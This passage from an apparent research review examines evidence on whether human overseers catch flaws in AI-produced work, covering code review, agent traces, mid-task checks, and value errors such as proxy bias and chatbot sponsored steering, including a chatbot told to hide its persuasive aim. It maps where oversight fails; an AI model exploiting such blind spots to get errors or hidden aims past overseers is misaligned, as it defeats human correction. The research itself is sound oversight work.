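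In the hiring policy, such a warning would probably mark the new requirement for three years' unbroken experience. A web search wouldn't help much then, because the problem isn't a false fact. Deleting the paragraph about gaps adds no new information, so it might not trigger a warning.

A version for value errors could instead mark every edit that changes who can apply or what applicants can tell the company, and show the relevant principle beside it. The manager would no longer have to remember the principle, only decide whether the edit conflicts with it. But somebody would have to choose what triggers the warning. If all six edits triggered it, the manager would again have to read everything.

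## Whether splitting a change into parts helps code reviewers find defects

Change-based code review is the closest everyday practice to approving an AI's revisions one at a time, and researchers have tested whether reviewers find more bugs when edits arrive in smaller parts. In this kind of review, a developer proposes a change to a program, usually through a pull request, which is a request to merge a set of edits into the main version. Another developer reads the diff, comments on particular lines, and approves the change or asks for more work. The next change then starts from the merged version. Most code changes at Microsoft and Google go through some form of review, according to slides by Bacchelli (2022).

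For the hiring policy, a single diff against the version in force would mark all six edits in one document. Separate pull requests would submit each edit, or each group of edits with one purpose, for separate approval. A manager could also read the finished policy with no edits marked. The experiments on splitting compare a single diff with separate ones, and none has a group that reads only the finished file. They therefore provide evidence about how to arrange revisions, but only indirect evidence about whether to show them.

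### Splitting the same work

Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, asked 28 developers to review two changes to a small arcade game. Twelve were professionals and the rest were graduate students. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other moved code that all the enemies used into one place. Together the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three deliberate bugs. Half the developers received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each change.

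| | One combined request | Two separate requests | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found (of 42) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| Wrongly reported issues | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time (seconds) | 831 | 759 | 0.66 |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Each group had 14 reviewers looking for three bugs each, or 42 chances to find a bug. The reviewers found 48 percent with the combined request and 40 percent with the separate ones. That gap could easily be due to chance, although a study this small could also have missed a moderate benefit. Both groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well, but the questions were easy, such as whether the changes involved an enemy's behaviour.

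The false-alarm rate is harder to work out, because a reviewer can object to any line. As a rough guide, suppose each of the seven files gave each reviewer one chance to raise a false alarm. With separate requests, the false-alarm rate would then fall from 6 to 1 percent, d′ would rise from about 1.5 to 2.1, and c from 0.8 to 1.3. People who reviewed the changes separately may have been better at telling sound code from faulty code but also more reluctant to object, which would explain why they caught no more bugs.

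This gain is fragile. Two more false alarms from the group reviewing separate requests would remove most of it, and di Biase and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the chance that one would look significant by luck. The gain also depends on how one researcher sorted the comments into wrong reports and suggestions. Reviewers of the separate requests left 20 comments that didn't identify a planted bug, compared with 13 from the other group, so a developer receiving their reviews would have had more to read.

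Screen recordings showed that reviewers of the separate requests opened more related files than the combined group did. Di Biase and colleagues think this made their reports more accurate. That may be true, but three of the six wrong reports in the combined group came from people who had already looked at the surrounding code.

### Understanding a change and finding its flaws

An earlier study was more favourable to splitting. Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, found that 17 percent of 453 changes in four open-source projects mixed unrelated purposes. They wrote a program that groups edited lines that depend on each other or follow the same pattern. They had 18 students answer questions about 12 mixed changes, six organised by file and six by purpose. The students scored an average of 9.40 when the changes were organised by purpose and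 7.94 when they were organised by file (p = 0.01), but they saved no time.

Most of the questions were about what a change was for, what it did, or which edits didn't fit a pattern. Only one was directly about whether anything was wrong. The display also partly showed some of the answers. For a question about whether a change fixed anything else, for example, it had already put the other fix in its own group. Tao and Kim also used only changes that their program had split the same way people did.

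One of the changes does show how splitting could expose a bug. A developer renamed an input to a function but forgot to update the line that used it. The developer noticed the mistake soon afterwards and said that no test seemed to catch it. Tao and Kim's program put the few lines involved in their own group, away from the main edit. The published scores combine all the questions, so they don't show how many students spotted the bug.

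The results of the two experiments can therefore both be true. Sorting edits by purpose seems to help people explain a complicated change, which they must do before judging whether it serves the right aim. But di Biase and colleagues' participants already understood the changes, and splitting the changes didn't help them find the bugs.

### Small changes and the time people give them

Much of the enthusiasm for small changes comes from comparing small changes with large ones, rather than the same change whole and split. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, had 50 developers, nearly all professionals, review a change of 31 lines and then two of 233 and 490 lines. The developers found an average of 59 percent of the bugs in the small change and 35 percent in the large ones.

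Some of those bugs may have been harder to find than others, so the researchers also compared bugs of one kind, in which the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order. Developers found such a bug 76 percent of the time in the small change. In the 490-line change, they found two similar bugs 36 and 32 percent of the time when it was the first large change they reviewed. The small change always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the lower rates. But developers found those two bugs about as often when they reviewed the 490-line change last, which suggests that tiredness wasn't the main cause.

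Reading speed may explain more. The developers spent an average of 8.5 minutes on the 31 lines, or fewer than four lines a minute. They read the larger changes at about 9 and 20 lines a minute. Some of the 490 lines in the largest change had only been moved, so reading those faster was reasonable. Still, at the pace of the small review, that change would have taken more than two hours instead of 24 minutes.

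This helps reconcile the large effect of size with di Biase and colleagues' result. Their two groups spent about the same time on the same 100 lines, so splitting the work didn't give any line more attention. Dividing a large change into small ones should help people find bugs if they review each part as carefully as they would a small change on its own, but it may not if they have a fixed half hour for all the parts. Baum and colleagues didn't test this, because their small change wasn't a piece of either large one. Their comparison also leaves out false alarms.

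### Where a flaw appears in the list

Any display of revisions has an order, and people tend to follow it. According to Bacchelli's slides, reviewers start with the file at the top in more than half of reviews, and almost 40 percent of their moves are to the next file in the list. Popular tools sort files alphabetically, so a file's name can determine when a reviewer reaches it.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 106 developers reviewed a change of five similar-sized files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. Some developers saw those two files swapped. One bug was in a shop's discount code. According to the notes above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10 percent off, but the code gave those at level 2 nothing. When this file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61 percent) found the bug,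 compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) when it came last. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.011).

The other bug overcharged for shipping to the UK. Fifty-two percent of reviewers found it when it was in the first file and 43 percent when it was in the last, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of reviewers thought the position of the bugs had not affected whether they found them.

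Fregnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in everyday reviews. In 219,476 pull requests, they found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for how many lines had changed and whether the file contained tests. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, but this finding and the experiment together suggest that reviewers check the end of a list less carefully.

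In the hiring policy, the fifth of six edits deletes the paragraph about gaps. A manager who reviewed the edits in order might give this one less thought than the first, although reviewing six short edits is much less tiring than reviewing five files of code. Someone reviewing only the final document could also pay less attention to its later parts. One simple precaution would be to have two people start from opposite ends.

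### Flaws spread across several places

A reviewer can see some bugs only by combining information from different parts of the code. Baum and colleagues call these delocalised defects. A call that passes two values in the wrong order is an example, since it looks fine until someone checks what order the function expects. Their averages for both kinds of bug give the following rates:

| Change reviewed | Bugs visible in one place | Bugs that require combining places |
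|---|---|---|
| 31 lines | 50% found (2 bugs) | 76% found (1 bug) |
| 233 lines | 41% found (7 bugs) | 21% found (3 bugs) |
| 490 lines | 35% found (7 bugs) | 35% found (2 bugs) |

With so few bugs, the differences may reflect how hard each bug was to find. But the table suggests spread-out bugs aren't always hard to find. In the small change, the function and the faulty call were only a few lines apart, and three-quarters of reviewers found the bug. Reviewers had much more to search and remember in the larger changes. Those with better working memory, the short-term store people use while thinking, tended to find more of the spread-out bugs (a rank correlation of 0.24) but no more of the others (−0.01).

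If that is right, edits that affect each other should stay together. Baum and colleagues tried to test this by showing some developers the parts of a change in an order that grouped related code and others in a poor order. In one comparison, with 18 people, developers found a median of 8.7 bugs an hour with the grouped order and 5.5 with the poor one. But the difference could be due to chance, and the other comparisons gave no clearer support.

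Records of real reviews also suggest that reviewers miss flaws that require a wider view. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one. Reviewers more often caught flaws they could recognise from a few lines, such as a wrongly calculated memory size, than flaws that required a broader understanding of the program, such as faults in how it manages logins. They were also more likely to miss a flaw when the change touched more directories.

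Paul and colleagues found the reviews that caught a flaw by searching comments for security words, and the reviews that missed one through later bug reports. The two methods may pick up different kinds of flaw, which would make the contrast look larger than it is. The study is also observational, and changes that touch many directories may be harder to review for other reasons.

None of these experiments set out to divide a single defect between two pull requests, which is what approving the hiring edits separately would do. Such a split would probably make the defect harder to find, given the evidence that people struggle to connect distant pieces. A manager who approved the evening interviews on Monday and the 24-hour deadline on Thursday would have to remember the first decision to notice that both made things harder for carers. A single diff of a one-page policy would show both edits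 together.

### Reviewing what AI agents write

AI agents now produce code faster than people can read it line by line, so Meta has tried another way to review it. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) propose that reviewers mainly check whether the AI did what the developer intended, and then read only the riskiest parts of the code. In their system, ARCTIC, one model reads the developer's conversation with the AI and lists what the developer wanted. Another describes what the new code does, without seeing that conversation. A third compares the two and gives a drift score from 0 to 100, where drift means distance from the request, not the gradual change over many edits discussed earlier. The score rises when the AI leaves a request unmet or adds something risky that nobody asked for.

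On 118 test changes, the system correctly classified 83 percent of those that people had judged perfectly aligned and 84 percent of those with major drift, but only about 35 percent of those with moderate or significant drift. When developers at Meta revised AI-written changes, those who saw the score reduced drift by 5.8 points more than those who didn't. However, the developers who saw the score had chosen to use the new display, so they may have been more careful anyway, and the same system measured the improvement.

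Developers could also approve some changes themselves when the signals looked good. Maddila and colleagues traced no defects to these changes, but teams later undid 0.33 percent of them, compared with 0.17 percent of ordinary changes. Both rates are low, and the changes weren't randomly assigned, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

Checking intent is closer to looking for value errors than checking syntax is, but it works only for stated aims. The company asked for a shorter and more consistent hiring policy, and managers asked for the travel requirement. If nobody mentioned caring duties in the conversation, a policy that disadvantaged carers could still have a low drift score. Adding the company's principles to the list of intentions might help if the model could also infer how evening interviews affect carers.

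On changes with a known problem, the part of the system that picks out risky code pointed to the right place in one of its top five warnings only about 10 percent of the time. That was three times the rate of Meta's earlier AI reviewer, but it is too low to justify skipping the rest of the code.

People do tend to look where an AI points. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave 29 developers whole programs to review, sometimes with a review by ChatGPT as a starting point. The developers kept 89 percent of the issues ChatGPT raised and mostly commented on the places it had mentioned. With its review, they found more minor issues than without it, but no more serious ones, and saved no time. A better AI reviewer might direct them to more serious problems, as Rosset and colleagues' checker seems to have done for agent recordings. But people may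 then be less likely to look carefully at a flaw the AI misses.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments about AI-written code than about human-written code, perhaps because they were more careful or the code had more problems. More than 95 percent of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or reported defects. Human reviewers also asked why the code was there and what it was meant to do, and those questions seem more likely to reveal a wrong aim.

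### How far a code defect resembles a value error

The discount bug in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment resembles a value error more than most bugs do, because the code broke a written rule by leaving out a group of people. Half of the 106 reviewers missed it, even though the rule was directly above the code. Code defects and value errors can both depend on connections between distant parts of the work or on something missing, so it seems reasonable to expect that limited time, a late position and scattered evidence would make value errors harder to find too.

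But once someone points out the missing discount, nobody has to debate whether level 2 customers matter. A team can also run the program for a customer at each level and see who pays too much. For the hiring policy, the company would have to decide which applicants to consider and how much disadvantage is acceptable. Code reviewers also have training and experience in recognising common bugs, while a manager may have little practice noticing who a policy leaves out.

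Records of past reviews can't easily fill the gap. Maddila and colleagues sorted 18,000 useful review comments into six themes, such as correctness, security and efficiency, and none is about whether the change should be made at all. They included only comments that led the author to edit the code. A reviewer who objects to the purpose of a change may get it withdrawn instead, and that objection would not be in the data.

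## Whether overseers catch more during an agent's work or after it

A code reviewer usually sees a finished change. An AI agent takes a series of actions, so its overseer can also step in while it works. In the hiring case, an agent might read last year's applicant data, make the six edits, change the scoring template and email the new policy to every manager. The overseer could read the action trace the next day or approve each action before the agent starts the next one.

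Overseers who take part in an agent's work can correct flaws earlier, even if they don't notice more of them. Objecting to the rule about unbroken experience before the agent alters the scoring template keeps it from building on a mistake, and objecting before the email goes out prevents harm that no later review can undo. Partly for this reason, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people need to assess an agent's actions while it is working. But overseers can only stop a flaw they recognise, and there is much less evidence on whether they recognise more flaws during the work than after it.

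### Reading the record afterwards

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the actions of Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, watch its browser or take over. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. Two people noticed that, one because the system asked about it and the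 other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Being able to watch an agent is therefore not much protection when people have other things to do.

The second study used finished runs. Participants used one of three summaries to judge whether the agent's answer was correct, and could also open the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
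|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Text linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People were worst at spotting wrong answers with the flowchart, which focused most on the process. They were best with the checklist, and general suspicion can't explain this, because they also accepted every right answer. But each summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, which may have differed in difficulty. People also spent about a third longer with the checklist and opened the full trace more often. Some found the checklist confusing, so it may have helped partly by making them go back to the details.

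People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible method is some evidence of a sound result, but a flowchart can show that the agent looked up a price without showing that it took the wrong one. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), which compares two ways of displaying a finished run, includes a similar error. An agent adding reviews to a spreadsheet correctly read the existing entries but didn't use them to filter out old reviews, so anyone skimming the record would see the expected step and could miss the mistake.

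Looking at the process helped some people notice a missing step. One participant realised that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which mattered for the task. An agent that never considers carers also leaves out a step, but the manager would have to know that the step belonged there to notice the omission.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with each display. Half the answers were wrong.

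The researchers reported differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the spread of individual results:

g = J × (average with new display − average with old display) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, combined across the two displays, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Before rounding, the difference is −41.2 seconds and s is 61.7 seconds. Dividing the difference by s gives about −0.67, and multiplying by J gives a g of −0.65.

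Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 to 77 percent (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so they caught no more errors with the new one. Accuracy rose because people rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one.

Confidence rose most when people were mistaken. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 with the old display and 4.82 with the new one (g = 0.85). With the old display, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one (5.05). An organisation could have used that difference to send doubtful approvals to a second reviewer. The difference disappeared with the new display, where confidence in accepted right answers averaged 4.71. The design may have contributed to this by putting a green tick beside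 each requirement recorded as met in the agent's own trace.

These effects are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain in speed includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence barely excludes it. Participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays.

### Taking part while the agent works

Sabouri and colleagues argue that someone who follows an agent as it works can compare each decision with what they expected, while someone who sees only the finished spreadsheet has to work backwards from its numbers to the assumptions behind them. They therefore think better displays of finished work are the wrong remedy. Their step-by-step agent, PISTA, begins with a list of requirements that the user can change. It pauses after changes and when it makes a choice that affects later steps. If a correction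 affects later calculations, PISTA redoes them and keeps the original version for comparison.

Sabouri and colleagues say that users caught errors that later review would have missed, but their experiment didn't measure this directly. Participants used PISTA and the ordinary agent on different tasks, so nobody looked for the same errors with both. The claim seems to be an inference from what participants did and said. To test it, researchers could note each error that a user caught midway, leave it in the spreadsheet, and ask other people to find it in the finished work.

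Sabouri and colleagues had also tried an early version with eight people. The pauses gave participants a chance to object, but all eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" because they were often unsure what to question. Five hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the correction would affect later steps.

People do interrupt agents that don't follow their wishes. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users stepping in when an agent missed a requirement, such as a $100 limit on a pair of shoes. Some stopped an agent before it made a mistake they couldn't reverse. These mistakes involve what the user wants, so they are closer to value errors than a wrong formula is. But a price limit is easy to check, and the user already had it in mind. Interruptions also don't show which problems users missed.

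Mitchell and colleagues think live oversight is necessary, but they warn that agents produce plans, reasoning and results faster than people can read them, and that frequent requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Their position paper includes no experiment. Still, fatigue could reduce the benefit of a tool like PISTA in daily use, and a study with one short task per tool would probably not show it.

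### Checks that cannot reveal the flaw

An overseer can take an active part in the work and still not test what matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed some automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, where it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read, edit and run the code and question the agent as much as they liked, but they saw each of the agent's changes only once it was complete.

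The study has usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed 28 of the defects and missed or failed to fix 43:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
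| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One program was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero.

In 29 of the 43 failures, people never tested for a specific problem. More frequent pauses might not have helped, since they could already stop and check at any time. For the hiring policy, a specific test would be working out what happens to an applicant who looks after a sick parent, while asking the AI whether the text is fair would be a general check.

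Participants rarely realised that their checks had failed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but they probably spent some of the extra time fixing the code.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 percent (10 of 36) to 51 percent (18 of 35). They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were more often the right ones. They may have learned what to look for or become warier. The researchers don't report how often participants wrongly objected to correct code, so d′ cannot be calculated.

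Wariness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because those 11 cases came from only six people, and over the whole experiment people did about equally well before and after a visible failure. If the effect holds up, an overseer who has approved a long run of sound actions will be poorly prepared to catch a flawed one.

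### What developers do in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about the coding agents they used at work. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers described their own behavior, and their accounts may differ from what they did.

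The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched agents at work, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. The researchers think this was mainly because the developers assigned small tasks that agents finished quickly. One developer also found that a misdirected agent didn't recover when corrected midway, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

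Developers put more of their effort into preparation and later review. Before the agent started, they restricted what it could do, agreed a plan with it and divided large jobs into pieces they could test. Afterwards they read diffs and ran tests. They had more to read after every correction, because the agent might also have changed other parts of the code.

One developer read and approved every line, but many took shortcuts. Some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they judged the plan instead of the code. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the agent's summary, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. The experiments show that these shortcuts can fail, because people can miss a wrong result when the process looks reasonable, and code with a silent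 defect can pass its tests.

The interviews also suggest that comparing checks during the work with checks after it leaves out the planning stage. A manager who told the AI at the start that caring duties must not count against applicants might prevent several of the six edits. This takes little effort, but the manager has to think of carers before seeing any text that might bring them to mind, and the agent has to follow the instruction.

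### Where to place a limited number of checks

Few people can follow every action an agent takes, so it matters when they check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, noticed that people who find an error at the end usually read the record from the beginning, correct the faulty step and have the agent redo everything after it. They built a model that places checks during the task to minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, these checks reduced task time by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. The gain is in the time it takes to repair errors, not in how many errors people notice.

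Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider an overseer who can afford only a fixed number of checks. They look for the schedule S that minimises

J(S) = E[ Σₜ (wₜ − Zₜ)² ] + Σₖ c(sₖ)

Here wₜ is what the finished work contains for step t, and Zₜ is what the overseer wanted there. The expected sum of the squared differences measures how far the work is from the overseer's intention. The kth check comes after step sₖ and costs c(sₖ).

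Luo and Ding assume that the agent's error grows with the number of steps since the last check, that a check removes a fixed share of the error in the new work, and that later checks take more effort because there is more to read. They prove that, under these assumptions, the gaps between checks in the best schedule never get shorter as the work goes on. If checking takes almost no effort, the gaps are roughly equal. If the effort rises steeply enough, all the checks should come at the start.

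In one of their examples, the work has ten steps and the overseer can make three checks. Suppose that expected error starts at 1 for the first step after a check and rises by 1 with each further step, that a check removes 80 percent of it, and that reading costs 0.4 for each step completed so far. The formula then gives these results, with a single final check added for comparison:

| Checks after steps | Remaining error | Cost of checking | Total |
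|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 28.6 | 2.4 | 31.0 |
| 10 only | 11.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 |

Checking along the way looks better than a single final check, but the model's assumptions largely guarantee this result. The model assumes that a check removes the same share of error whether it comes early or late, so it can't show when people catch the most errors. It also assumes that every check puts the agent back on course, even if the check corrects very little of the work already done. But a manager who approved the rule about unbroken experience without thinking of carers would not put the agent back on course.

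Luo and Ding's experiments don't fill this gap, because language models played the overseer and could see a description or an example of the desired result. When an agent wrote a literature review for each of 40 papers, the reviews scored between 4.86 and 5.06 out of 10 under all five schedules with three checks, too close to tell the schedules apart, and 3.93 with no checks. Timing seemed to matter more for ten web pages, which scored 7.74 with checks after steps 1, 3 and 6, but 6.58 with checks after steps 7, 8 and 9. Evenly spaced checks, after steps 2, 5 and 8, scored 7.56, so there is only weak evidence for spacing checks further apart as the work proceeds.

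The formula also adds up errors step by step, so it leaves out harm that comes from a combination of steps. An early check on the hiring policy could catch a wrong aim, but one edit is too few to show a pattern. Luo and Ding suggest that in practice the last check could come when the work is complete. For a flaw spread over six edits, that check is probably the most important.

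## Whether results on factual errors carry over to value errors

Most of the experiments so far tested whether people could find a wrong price, a bug or a faulty calculation. But Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and Laux and Ruschemeier read this as covering fundamental rights as well as accuracy. On that reading, someone overseeing a hiring system would have to watch for discrimination, and a person who is good at finding faulty calculations may not be good at finding discrimination.

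A factual error involves a false statement or an invalid step, so a reader who checks every step should eventually find it. In the hiring policy, every reason the AI gave may be true, and the error is that it left something out. People may also keep disagreeing about how much disadvantage to carers is too much.

Overseers often know less than the AI about the facts, but they bring their own values to a review. Some value errors could therefore be easier to notice than factual ones, especially when the work openly mentions the group it harms.

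### Open bias and hidden bias

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared open bias with bias that is harder to see. Its 350 participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, and saw an AI's prediction for each applicant. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each detail of the application, such as the size of the loan, had contributed to the AI's prediction.

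The researchers built the AI to be biased against women. They took real loan records, gave each borrower an invented gender so that women repaid late more often than men, and trained a simple model on those records. In one version, the model used gender and participants could see it. In the other, the model used the applicant's university instead, and participants never saw gender. University was a proxy for gender, meaning it carried information about gender, because some of the universities were women's colleges. In the first round of both versions, the AI predicted that two of five women and three of five men would repay.

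Nobody mentioned fairness until the end of that round, when participants rated how fair the AI had been across genders. The table shows how seeing the chart changed their ratings and their own predictions. Changes in brackets could be due to chance.

| Effect of adding the chart | AI used gender | AI used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89 | (+0.11) |
| Women predicted to repay | −13 points | −7 points |
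| Men predicted to repay | (−4 points) | (0 points) |
| Women's rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy of predictions | +4 points | +2 points |

People shown the chart noticed the bias when one of the bars was for gender, but not when the bias came through the applicant's university. Some thought the bars showed how good the colleges were. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

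People without the chart were much like someone reviewing only the final output. They could hardly have detected the bias from ten predictions, since two women against three men is a difference of one applicant. So seeing more of the AI's work helped people recognise a value error when it was plainly visible. However, the chart summarised single decisions and didn't show a series of steps or edits. There was also no fair model for comparison. Some people may object to any chart that includes gender, so the lower ratings may partly reflect a change in the criterion rather than a higher d′.

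The hiring policy is closer to the university version because its demand for unbroken experience is a proxy for caring duties, and none of the six edits mentions carers. General trust in AI may also matter more when bias works through a proxy. Participants who trusted AI more at the start rated the university-based model as fairer, but trust had no clear effect on ratings of the gender-based one.

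### Noticing unfairness and acting on it

In both versions, people who saw the chart also expected fewer women to repay. So the group that best recognised the gender bias also followed it more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart helped people rationalise the AI's predictions instead of challenging them. However, participants in every condition were fairer than the AI alone.

Their predictions also became more accurate, because the researchers had built the bias into the records, where women did repay late more often. If the researchers had measured only accuracy, the chart would have looked like an improvement. Results on factual errors may therefore not carry over to value errors, since a display can make people more accurate by helping them copy a bias.

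Before a second round, the researchers told everyone that the AI had accepted women at about 65 percent of the rate for men, when it should have been at least 80 percent. Some participants in the university version also learned which universities were mostly associated with women. Among those who had the chart, getting both pieces of information lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 and raised the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates by 0.16. Among those without the chart, it lowered the rating by 0.42 but raised the ratio by only 0.06, which could be due to chance. Knowing about the bias seems to have changed decisions mainly when people could also see where it entered each prediction.

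Much of that gain only made up for the harm the chart had done earlier. People with the chart and the full warning ended up 0.03 closer to equal treatment than people with neither, a difference that could also be due to chance. For the hiring policy, a comparable warning would say that career breaks are much more common among carers. It might help the manager a good deal, but someone would have to think of writing it.

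In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles came from altered criminal records. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart warning how biased the AI was for or against an ethnic group. The researchers measured each person's bias as the absolute difference between their accuracy for Black and white candidates, and did the same for male and female candidates.

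On most measures, people were significantly fairer with the chart than when they decided alone. The improvement over plain recommendations was marginal. But the number of decisions differed between conditions, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. The last column of the table shows the average gap expected from unbiased people who, like these participants, are right 60 percent of the time.

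| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy gap by race | Accuracy gap by sex | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues say a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, because the gaps they observed are no larger than chance would produce. The study therefore gives little reason to believe the chart made people's decisions fairer.

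The chart also didn't significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. People agreed with the AI 58.9 percent of the time without the chart and 56.6 percent with it (p = 0.305). There was little bias to reduce, since the recommendations were right half the time and someone who ignored them would have agreed with about half. The researchers also filled the charts with random numbers, so nobody could have used them to tell a biased recommendation from a fair one. At most, the experiment could have shown that a reminder about bias changes how people decide.

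### Steering in finished answers

An AI that recommends what a sponsor wants instead of what the user wants makes a value error, even if everything it writes is true. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people notice. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of early 2026. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

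Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
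| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The low scores came mostly from people who noticed nothing. When the chatbot tried to persuade without labels, only 22.3 percent of people reported any bias, but the books those people named were sponsored 80 percent of the time. The figures also imply that about one in ten people reported bias when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first. If those reports count as false alarms, d′ was about 0.5 for the chatbot that tried to persuade and 0.25 for the one that hid its aim. These values are rough because listing sponsored books first is also a mild form of bias.

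Labels roughly doubled the detection score but didn't significantly reduce the number of people who chose a sponsored book. As with the loans, noticing a problem didn't necessarily lead people to act on it. The score with labels may be too low, since some people may not have thought of openly labelled promotion as bias.

In Salvi and colleagues' study, the chatbot rarely made outright false claims. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, but it suggests how a careful reader can miss steering. Each caveat may be fair and each flat description accurate, so the reader would have to notice the lack of enthusiasm.

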